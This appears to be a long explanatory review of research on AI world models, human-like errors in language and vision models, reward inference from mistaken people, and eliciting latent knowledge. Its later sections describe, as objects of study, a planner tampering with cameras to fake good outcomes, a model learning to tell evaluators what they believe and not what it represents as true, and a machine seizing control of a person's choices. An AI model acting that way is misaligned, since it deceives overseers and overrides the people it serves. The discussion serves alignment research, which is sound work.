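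If δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.06 for the rug and about 0.02 for the bare floor, where the probability of a fall is 0.02. An agent this capable therefore can't act as though the rug were as safe as the floor. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, the error can be almost five times that, so an agent can meet the standard while being badly wrong about unlikely disasters.

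The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that consider only the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. For example, it can judge whether the corner ahead is closer to the station than the one behind without knowing how likely it is to reach either corner.

Real agents won't do well at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested some that failed completely at certain goals. In random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, they could still recover fairly accurate transition models from these agents, as long as the agents did well on average. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

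*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't observe the full state, provided that δ is less than one half. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, an observer can still recover the transition probabilities from its choices. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals in the proof refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can observe them. Such an agent can move around at random and eventually try every action in every state, so its only real decision is which bet to accept, and it has to know the odds to choose well. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know them. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

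The theorem is consistent with the evidence from taxi routes and chess, because those networks don't meet its conditions. The taxi network trained on shortest routes did one task well but failed when a small change required different routes. The theorem implies that an inaccurate map must eventually cause such failures, since an agent can't succeed at enough long and varied goals without accurate transition probabilities.

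Richens and colleagues say the theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A large enough set of local rules that produced the right choice for every goal would also meet the theorem's conditions. It would then contain an accurate world model in their sense, even if no linear probe could find one in its activity.

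## Do AI systems make human errors, and for the same reasons?

An agent's mistakes, like its good choices, don't reveal how it arrived at them. Suppose two pupils each get 30 of 100 exam questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 9 questions (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If they are both wrong on 27 and give the same wrong answers, their errors must be related. Perhaps they find the same questions hard, they have the same faulty textbook, or one copied from the other.

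To compare AI systems with people, researchers need to find out whether both make the same error, on the same items, and for the same reason. The reason is the hardest to establish because most AI systems learn from text and pictures that people made, so they can copy a human error without sharing its cause.

### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one story, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove, but people often answer "warmer". The 433 questions covered 11 kinds of everyday knowledge, such as how things spill, move and change. Some asked for the outcome of an event and others for its likely cause.

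People were right 71 per cent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87, and stronger models have appeared since. But the model that best matched people's answers, gemma-4-12b, was right only 61 per cent of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged the results for each kind of question, separately for causes and outcomes. Across these 22 averages, the model's preference for the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy.

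A correlation between averages can hide large differences on single questions. In another set of questions, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only a word that shouldn't matter. When coffee was on the table, 79 per cent of people answered correctly that it would get colder after Ali turned on the stove. When stew was on the table, fewer than 1 per cent did. Across this set, the correlation between gemma-4-12b and people was only 0.40.

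The strongest models matched people less closely because they avoided many of the errors people made. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning for questions people got wrong more often, so some questions may be harder for both people and the model.

People might have made these errors through inattention or guesswork. To check, Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and later repeated the questions that each person had got wrong. People's accuracy in the two rounds correlated at 0.60, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Studdiford and Lupyan also estimate that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer about 3.8 times as likely. This figure is hard to interpret because they describe repeating only the questions people got wrong, which leaves no questions with correct first answers for comparison. Their methods section also gives different totals,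 of 49 people in the retest and 25 models. Still, at least some of the errors seem to be systematic.

These answers may not all be errors. In ordinary conversation, people don't mention a stove unless it matters, so a listener may reasonably assume that Ali is heating the stew. That listener understands heat correctly but has made a different assumption about what is happening in the kitchen. When more than 99 per cent of people give the "wrong" answer, the problem may lie in the question. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only for the more likely of two answers.

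### Do people match patterns too?

To find out what produces the human-like answers, Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on the models' *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. They wrote six variants of each question. Three changed a relation that determined the correct answer, such as by putting a painting south of Ali instead of north. The other three changed an irrelevant detail, such as by replacing the painting with a mountain.

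While a model processed the original question, researchers replaced one attention head's activity with that head's activity on a variant of the question, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. They called a head content-sensitive if irrelevant details affected it more than relations did, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true. Switching off the most content-sensitive heads reduced gemma-4-12b's agreement with people much more than switching off the same number of random heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had even less effect than switching off random ones. The results were similar across 15 models.

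Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching to answer everyday causal questions. On this view, people and models respond to the whole situation, including irrelevant details, instead of applying an abstract model of it.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model agree less with people, but part of that drop may come from general damage. These heads tend to be in the earlier layers, where damage spreads furthest, and switching them off also reduced the model's accuracy. The random heads used for comparison came from anywhere in the network, and choosing them from the same layers would have been fairer.

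Drawing conclusions about people from models is more doubtful, because nobody intervened on people. A language model learns to predict what people write. If people's errors came from mental simulations that leave things out, their writing would contain those errors, and a model could learn to reproduce them from patterns of words without running such simulations itself.

The best evidence about people is the contrast between coffee and stew, which doesn't depend on the models. It counts against the idea that people apply a rule about heat regardless of what is being heated. But someone who simulates the scene could also respond differently to coffee and stew, because stew is usually on a stove and coffee often isn't.

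One of Studdiford and Lupyan's results also fits the pattern-matching account poorly. They suggest that a city brings a map to mind and a painting brings a room to mind. They write in their discussion that people did better with distant things when using compass directions and with nearby things when using "in front" and "behind". But their figures show that people did better with distant things in both cases, with 64 per cent against 58 per cent for compass directions and 75 per cent against 67 per cent for "in front" and "behind".

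Studdiford and Lupyan are describing what people usually do, not claiming that people lack abstract causal models. They point out that people can step back and notice these errors. Showing people a real kitchen, with the pot visibly on the table, would help test their claim. If the errors disappeared, they probably came from how people interpret a story rather than how they reason about heat.

### A line and eleven dots

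In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed people a picture with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right, and asked which dot the line would hit if it continued. The correct answer is the top dot, but only 6 of 131 people chose it, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots from the top. Older research found that people see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are, which would produce an error in this direction.

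Watanabe and colleagues put the same questions to five vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Only 2 of 299 answers were correct. All five models erred in the same direction as people, so the researchers conclude that the models share the human bias.

However, the correct dot is at the top of the column, so any error must be in that direction. To measure the illusion, Watanabe and colleagues asked people and models to count once from the top and once from the bottom, and averaged how many dots off the two answers were. People scored 4.15, and the models scored 4.91, 4.95, 5.17, 6.04 and 7.78. Ignoring the line and always choosing the middle dot would give a score of 5, and three of the models scored within 0.2 of that.

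Counting from both the bottom and the top provides another check. The nth dot from the bottom is dot 12 − n from the top, so someone who has a particular dot in mind should give two answers that add up to 12.

| | Answer counting from the top | Answer counting from the bottom | Second answer, converted to count from the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 5.64 |
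| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 7.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 8.03 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 9.52 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 4 on average whichever end it counted from, so its two answers refer to dots almost four places apart. The two Qwen models answered about 5 both times. This looks more like a preference for certain numbers than a misjudgment of the line. Gemini's two answers are consistent with a single dot, and GPT-5.5's nearly are, but both models' dots are much further down than the ones people chose.

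Watanabe and colleagues also trained linear probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using 68 similar pictures with lines at different angles. Probes on the part of the network that processes images located the correct dot with an average error of 0.71 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4 to 6 dots. The network therefore contains accurate information about the line that doesn't reach its answer.

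They then looked for where in the network the answer goes wrong. The language part has 64 layers, and a method called a *logit lens* estimates which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When they started the answer with a phrase about where the line would hit, "1" was the leading digit between about layers 35 and 45. Later layers replaced it, and at the end "5" had a probability of 0.29 and "1" only 0.04.

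Watanabe and colleagues take this to mean that the model finds the right answer and then overwrites it with a human-like one. This is possible, but the right answer was "1" every time, so the middle layers might favour "1" for another reason, perhaps because it is a common number. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the test with lines that hit other dots. Watanabe and colleagues list their use of a single picture as a limitation and recommend testing one in which the correct dot is in the middle.

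### Illusions that aren't there

The study used an obscure illusion because a model can recognise a famous one and repeat what people say about it. None of the four models named the obscure one in 80 attempts, while two of them named three classic illusions every time.

There was good reason to worry that models were just recognizing familiar illusions. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that things really were as they seemed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In Ullman's version, one line was much longer. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro still reported illusions in most of the altered pictures, and in nearly all of them when the question described the picture as an illusion. Ullman did not test people because he took it as obvious that they would not make this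 mistake.

More recent models do better, though not on every figure. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on newly drawn versions of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a reversed version, in which the misleading parts favoured the opposite answer, and a control version without those parts. A model that only recognises the Müller-Lyer figure, or prefers to answer "top", will follow the reversal no more often than chance.

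When Sonnet was allowed extra reasoning and named one side as longer, larger or lighter, it chose the side that the illusion favours 81 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent after Watanabe told it that the two sides were equal. For 16 of the 25 illusions, the answers depended on the misleading parts of the picture. But for several illusions, both models gave the usual answer to the control pictures too. When the shapes that normally suggest a triangle faced outwards, the models still reported a triangle in at least 90 per cent of cases.

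These answers may not be errors, because Watanabe asked which line *looks* longer, and it is reasonable to answer that as people would. When asked which line is *actually* longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. This is strikingly similar to people, who still see the lines as unequal after measuring them. However, as Watanabe points out, the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. In the dot study, the models were asked where the line would go, so their wrong answers were real errors.

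### Inherited forecasts and tall towers

If models inherit errors from people, their errors should follow the same pattern as the errors people made before the models existed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this shared pattern in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes were already known, and Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

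The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively a single forecaster. But errors measured this way correlate even when forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose two people each forecast by picking a random number between 40 and 60 per cent, and half of the questions turn out "yes". Both will be about 50 points too low whenever the answer is "yes" and about 50 points too high whenever it is "no", so their errors will correlate at about 0.99. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

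Spiro's evidence for inheritance is a correlation of 0.87 between the models' biases and those of the Metaculus community before ChatGPT. Spiro averaged each group's biases within five topics and correlated the two sets of averages. With only five pairs, chance alone could produce a correlation this strong about 5 per cent of the time. Without technology, where both groups overestimated by 25 points, the correlation would be about 0.55. For questions that closed after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro calls the result suggestive, which seems fair.

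AI systems can also make humanlike errors without inheriting them from humans. In *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models whether stacks of two to six objects would stay up. The nine open models they analysed were right between 51 and 58 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for human experts. The models predicted a collapse more often for taller stacks. Most still did so when Han and colleagues made tall stacks by piling up copies of short ones, which hardly changed the balance, but the bias disappeared in the Qwen family.

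Han and colleagues call the bias human-like, and it resembles the rule of thumb "If it's tall, it'll fall". But they report only how accurate the experts were, not whether the experts expected more collapses from taller stacks. They also suggest a simpler explanation for the models' bias, that taller things are less stable in everyday life. A machine could learn that from pictures of towers without learning from people's judgements.

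### Do models exaggerate human biases?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that language models exaggerate people's biases, and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. The article is a commentary on earlier studies, including two that Lehr and Banaji worked on. Much of the evidence concerns social groups. In a 2024 study it describes, models read the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes.

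A model can exaggerate a human bias simply by always giving the most likely answer. If 60 per cent of people give a biased answer to a question, a model that has learned this perfectly but always gives the most likely answer will be biased 100 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers about the line and the dots varied only about a quarter as much as people's. A fair test of exaggeration therefore has to compare how strong the tendency is, not only how often the most common answer appears.

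Other studies contradict the general claim. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) scored answers as positive when they moved in the direction of a known human bias and negative when they moved the other way. Every model's average was negative, between −0.23 and −0.10, so the models mostly moved away from the human bias, except on anchoring. A model that overcorrects is still biased, but it isn't exaggerating a human error.

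Older models also gave mixed results. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and others. As models advanced, their answers to questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, became more human-like, while their answers to questions about beliefs were often rational. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of the GPT-4o generation were less prone than people to several cognitive biases but worse at logical reasoning.

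Avoiding a bias doesn't show that a model reasons well, either. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. Textbooks explain the famous tests of bias and give the correct answers, so a model could also pass those tests by copying.

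### Errors people don't make

Adults know that pouring water into a narrower glass doesn't change how much water there is, a principle psychologists call *conservation*. Young children often get this wrong because they go by appearances. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 models on frames from 384 videos. In half of the videos, someone rearranged coins or straws, reshaped playdough or poured liquid without changing the quantity. The other half looked similar, but the quantity did change.

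Six adults who saw a sample of the same frames were right 98.35 per cent of the time. The models scored between about 20 and 69 per cent, and guessing among the three answers would give 33. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, which suggests that many answered "same" by default.

Luo and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model was right about both videos in a matched pair. A model that always answers "same" would score zero. Of the 112 models, 82 scored below 10 per cent. They report that only three models beat chance: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they put chance at 33 per cent, and random guessing would get both videos right only a ninth of the time, or 11 per cent. By that standard, the 82 models are still below chance, but more than three of the others may have beaten it.

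The models' habit of answering "same" seems to come from text, from which they apparently learned that quantities are conserved. When Luo and colleagues replaced the videos with blank white images, 62 of the models still answered "same" between about 70 and 86 per cent of the time. With the real videos, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time when the quantity stayed the same, so the videos mostly seem to have made their answers worse. Their typical mistake is to answer "same" when the quantity has changed, whereas young children typically say it has changed when it hasn't.

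Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones when the quantity stayed the same, and only somewhat better when it changed. But the three best performers date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

Another test shows that a system can err in the same direction as people without matching their pattern of errors. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) asked models whether short videos were playing forwards or backwards. In an earlier experiment with these videos, people misjudged 39 per cent of the reversed videos as playing forwards, but only 9 per cent of the forward ones as playing backwards. The models also favoured "forward", and Qwen2-VL-7B gave that answer every time, an extreme form of the human bias.

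People easily notice when a video shows snow leaping back onto a roof, but the models that Matta and colleagues tested often didn't. On 212 clips, people were 89 per cent accurate, while most of the models were close to 50 per cent and the best was about 29 points behind people. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Matta and colleagues kept only clips on which people largely agreed, and people watched them at about 30 frames per second while the models received 2 or 4.

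### Different limits

People and machines also work under different constraints. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that three limits shape human intelligence. People have less than a million hours to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else's head.

These limits need not apply to machines in the same form. GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion pieces of text, which Griffiths calculates would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. A computer can use a huge table to solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers need about 50, but their method fits in a short booklet. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned directly to another.

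Resource rationality attributes anchoring in people to the effort of further thought. If AI models were biased for the same reason, extra reasoning should reduce the bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and the reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four families. People didn't improve much when the stakes rose either, so effort may be the wrong explanation for some biases in both people and models.

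The models' errors come more from their data, training objective and design. Text that states the law of conservation teaches a model to answer "same" without using the images. Training a model to predict what people write also rewards it for reproducing their mistakes. According to Luo and colleagues, most vision-language models rely on components designed for still images, which are poorly suited to following a quantity as it changes. In one model they examined, wrong answers of "same" were associated with too much attention to the first frame.

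The last of Griffiths's limits, limited communication, also affects how errors combine. Averaging people's answers cancels some of their errors because people learn separately, but copies of one model share their errors.

### Copied, shared or unexplained

Some of the errors that machines share with people would probably remain even if the machines learned nothing from people's words or judgements. These include the bias against tall towers, since tall things do fall more easily, and the tendency to answer "forward", since almost everything that people or cameras record happens forwards. In these cases, people and machines face the same problem and arrive at the same rule. A 2018 study that Watanabe also worked on provides stronger evidence, because its networks learned to predict video and reproduced an illusion of motion without any descriptions of illusions to copy.

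Copying from human text is the most likely explanation for social stereotypes and for many of the answers about soup and stew. Stories seldom mention a stove that doesn't matter, so a model trained on stories will treat the stove as relevant. Copying can also make machines less like people, because models trained on text about illusions and conservation make errors that someone looking at one of Ullman's altered pictures, or at a blank screen, doesn't make.

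Other similarities remain unexplained. It isn't clear why anchoring is the human bias that language models keep, or whether models overestimate technology because forecasters do. For the line and the dots, it isn't even clear that the models share the human error. Testing the models with a line that hits the middle dot would help settle this. People who see lines as flatter than they are should choose a dot below the middle, and so should any model with the same bias, but a model that always names the middle dot would be right.

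## What happens when an AI learns from people whose models are wrong?

Many AI systems treat what people do as evidence of what they want. This is risky because a person's choices depend on their world model as well as their goals, so a mistake in their world model can look like a preference.

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. A machine can then pursue the same reward in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. Economists had already worked on a very similar problem, for example to predict how people would respond to a new tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields separately arrived at the same formula for how people choose.

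### Working backwards from a choice

The formula gives the probability that a person in state s takes action a:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum covers every action the person could take. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person expects after taking action a, and β measures how reliably they choose the action with the highest Q. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose that action. Economists explain the randomness by assuming that people respond partly to things the observer can't see.

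The expected reward depends in turn on what the person thinks will happen:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here γ reduces the weight of later rewards, V(s′) is the total reward the person expects from the next state onwards, and p̂ is the person's own transition model. Most methods use the true transition model instead, and so assume that people know how the world works.

Suppose a driver takes a 15-minute road although a 10-minute road is open. An observer who assumes that the driver's beliefs are correct has to conclude that the driver likes the slower road enough to accept 5 extra minutes. But if the driver wrongly thinks the faster road is closed, that mistake is enough to explain the choice.

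The choices of many drivers allow a more precise estimate. Suppose that 95 out of 100 similar drivers take the longer road one morning, and that β is 1 when reward is measured in minutes. Let b be the value they place on the longer road, in minutes, and q the probability they give to the short road being closed. Anyone who finds it closed has to turn back and spends 25 minutes on the trip, so the drivers expect the short road to take 10(1 − q) + 25q = 10 + 15q minutes. The formula then gives

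b + 15q − 5 = ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9

and so b + 15q ≈ 7.9. An observer who assumes that the drivers know the road is open (q = 0) will infer a liking worth 7.9 minutes. One who assumes that they don't care which road they take (b = 0) will infer that they see a 53 per cent chance of closure. Every combination in between fits equally well, however many drivers make the same choice. Telling the drivers that the road is open would separate the explanations, because only those who doubted it would have a new reason to switch.

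A route planner that treated the false belief as a preference would recommend the longer road even to people who know the short one is open. Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Over so many trips, drivers' individual mistakes may largely cancel out, but a mistake that most drivers share will still look like a preference.

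### When the observer misjudges the person

False beliefs are only one reason people fail to choose what is best for them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead, and so walks to a nearby reward without considering a better one further away. An observer who assumes the person considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the other, or more. In the simulations, wrongly assuming the standard formula did far more harm than the irrationality itself. When the observer knew how the person was irrational, some kinds of irrationality made the person's goals easier to infer.

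The observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will learn that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot believes the person chose the worst option and learns the opposite of what they want.

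Small errors in the model of the person can have large effects. Suppose the observer of the two roads assumes that the drivers' beliefs are correct. If 9,900 out of 10,000 drivers take the longer road, the formula gives a liking worth 9.6 minutes. If a slight habit raises the number to 9,999, the formula gives 14.2 minutes, although the share of drivers taking that road has risen by less than one percentage point.

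*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that small biases, if chosen to do the most damage, can produce errors of any size in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Under these conditions, better models of people guarantee better inferences, so studying human error is still useful despite the worst case.

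### Landing with the wrong physics

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimated people's false beliefs directly. They gave people tasks with known goals and looked for a transition model under which their actions made sense.

A single task isn't enough to infer a person's model from their actions. Someone steering towards a target might believe that every key moves them closer to it, and any sequence of key presses would fit that belief. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks with different targets. In some versions they also assumed that the person's model was similar to the real one.

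The first tests of the method used simulated players. In one, the arrow keys accelerated a point that then kept moving, but the player acted as though the keys set the point's speed directly and releasing them would stop it, so the player often swung the point back and forth around the target or sent it off the screen. The method correctly recovered this false belief. In another test, the player had mixed up the keys. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from this player's behaviour, but it inferred accurate ones when it used the method's estimate of what the player believed the keys did.

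Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks. Each person practised briefly and then played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. The estimated model was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. The program helped by working out where a player expected each key press to take the spacecraft, then choosing the action that would come closest to taking it there.

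With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, by margins far too large to be due to chance (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33). They also agreed more strongly that the game carried out their intended actions, with the average rating rising from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

These results show that the estimated model was useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who knew exactly how the spacecraft moved but reacted slowly would also play as though the game were slower. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make landing easier for anyone. Comparing it with a program that only slowed the spacecraft down would have tested this.

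### Goals and errors that fit the same behaviour

Reddy and colleagues could estimate people's beliefs because they knew the goals and assumed that people planned sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour can't reveal someone's goals without such assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* f, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and slips. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = f(R), and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy. The driver on the longer road might, for example

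- want nothing, and take that road regardless
- want to do exactly what they do, and do it perfectly
- want to avoid everything they do, and always choose the worst option.

Each of these explanations can fit everything the driver would do in any situation, so even unlimited observation can't rule them out.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any program that produces both f and R needs only one more step, applying f to R, to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each of the three absurd explanations takes only a few more lines than the policy, so all three are among the simplest.

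The true explanation is probably more complicated, because it has to include details such as how strongly anchoring affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and how strongly it affects what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. Their argument that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite doesn't depend on it. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, and adds little to the program's length in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

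To get an answer, the observer has to add assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible planning, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. An observer who assumes that drivers prefer shorter trips, other things being equal, and act sensibly on their beliefs can rule out all three absurd explanations. The observer still has to decide whether the drivers like the long road or wrongly believe the short one is closed, and can find out by telling them the short road is open and seeing whether they switch. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind.

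Another approach is to learn from examples in which people's goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses such examples to train a system to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The method doesn't require specifying in advance how people plan or what mistakes they make, but it assumes that other people make mistakes similar to those in the examples.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confident play that his hand is better. An observer could tell which she wants by seeing whether her decision depends on her cards or on Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what each part of Alice's decision process represents, which is as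 hard to establish for a brain as for a trained network.

Allowing for mistakes has its own danger, because an AI that can dismiss any choice as a mistake can always find a reason to overrule the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a simple case where a machine trying to maximise an imperfectly rational person's reward does better by taking control of the person's behaviour. In the example of the two roads, such a machine might force the driver onto the short road instead of explaining that it is open.

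### Do language models expect too much of people?

Language models have to predict what people will do and infer what they want, usually without applying an explicit formula for human choice. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' predictions with people's decisions in 9,831 choices between gambles. For example, a person might choose between a certain $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $12. The gamble is worth more on average, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

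When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices of someone who always picks the gamble worth more on average, but only 0.48 with people's actual choices. Some of the gap could arise because GPT-4o gave a single answer to each question, whereas people's choices varied. But when it predicted what share of people would choose each gamble, its predictions were only slightly less rational. Its answers were closer to people's actual choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose instead.

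People make a similar mistake about one another. In a second task, the models compared 47 choices of sweets by how strongly each showed that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to what someone would infer by assuming that the chooser was rational. If people judge a model by whether it seems to understand others, it may therefore pass even though it mispredicts what others do.

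A guessing game gives similar results. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33. If they have all thought of that, the best choice is about 22, and continuing this reasoning leads to 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) found that four of the five models they tested generally chose lower numbers than people do. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models often lose such games because they overestimate how logically their opponents play.

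The models might have been repeating the textbook answer of 0, but their choices in a two-player version make this less likely. With two players, the average is halfway between their numbers and the target is below it, so the lower number always wins. A player who chooses 0 therefore can't lose, but the models didn't choose it consistently. They also adjusted their numbers to the kind of opponent described to them. Both studies mainly tested models from 2024, so newer ones may predict people better.

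### Answers that people would accept

A different problem arises when an AI's world model is better than that of the people who train it. Suppose a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner looks for actions that lead to footage people like. In an example from LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, one plan tampers with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering, because the tampering produces the footage, but people can't detect it from the footage alone. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report facts like this.

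An obvious way to train a model to answer questions is to reward the answers that people judge correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two ways a model could then learn to answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have.

Suppose people check the answers to 10,000 questions. If they judge every answer correctly and the model represents everything accurately, the translator and the simulator will both get full marks. If people are wrong about 200 of the questions, the simulator can still get full marks, but the translator will get only 98 per cent, so training will favour the simulator. The model could learn to reproduce the checkers' systematic errors, but not their random slips. Systematic errors may also survive repeated checking, since people can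 hold on to a wrong model of the world despite contrary evidence.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if the checking during training is perfect. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Suppose its developers check its answers against the same reports, and the station's wind gauge jams after training and always shows no wind. An honest AI that learned of the fault would estimate the wind from the other measurements, while an AI that simulated its developers would answer "no wind" if they didn't know about the fault. The two AIs could have given identical answers throughout training.

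The theorem shows only that this kind of training can't rule out dishonesty, not that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal activity. Linear probes can sometimes read information that a network leaves out of its answers, as they did for the picture of the line and the dots. But if people supply the labels for training a probe, the labels will contain their systematic errors, and the probe may learn to predict what people believe.

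Some recent proposals try to separate truth from opinion during training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a language model how good its evaluator is, varying the evaluator's quality during training, and then asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model can extrapolate correctly beyond the evaluators it was trained with. The model might instead learn what people imagine an ideal evaluator would think.

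*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a sentence such as "AI will never surpass humans" in the training data shows only that someone wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a related design that words claims about the world differently from reports of what people say, so that a user can ask whether something is true rather than whether a person would say it. The paper acknowledges that this method might miss beliefs the model can't express in words. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked on this problem, has discussed several other proposals and given at least one counterexample to each.

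### Caring about things that may not exist

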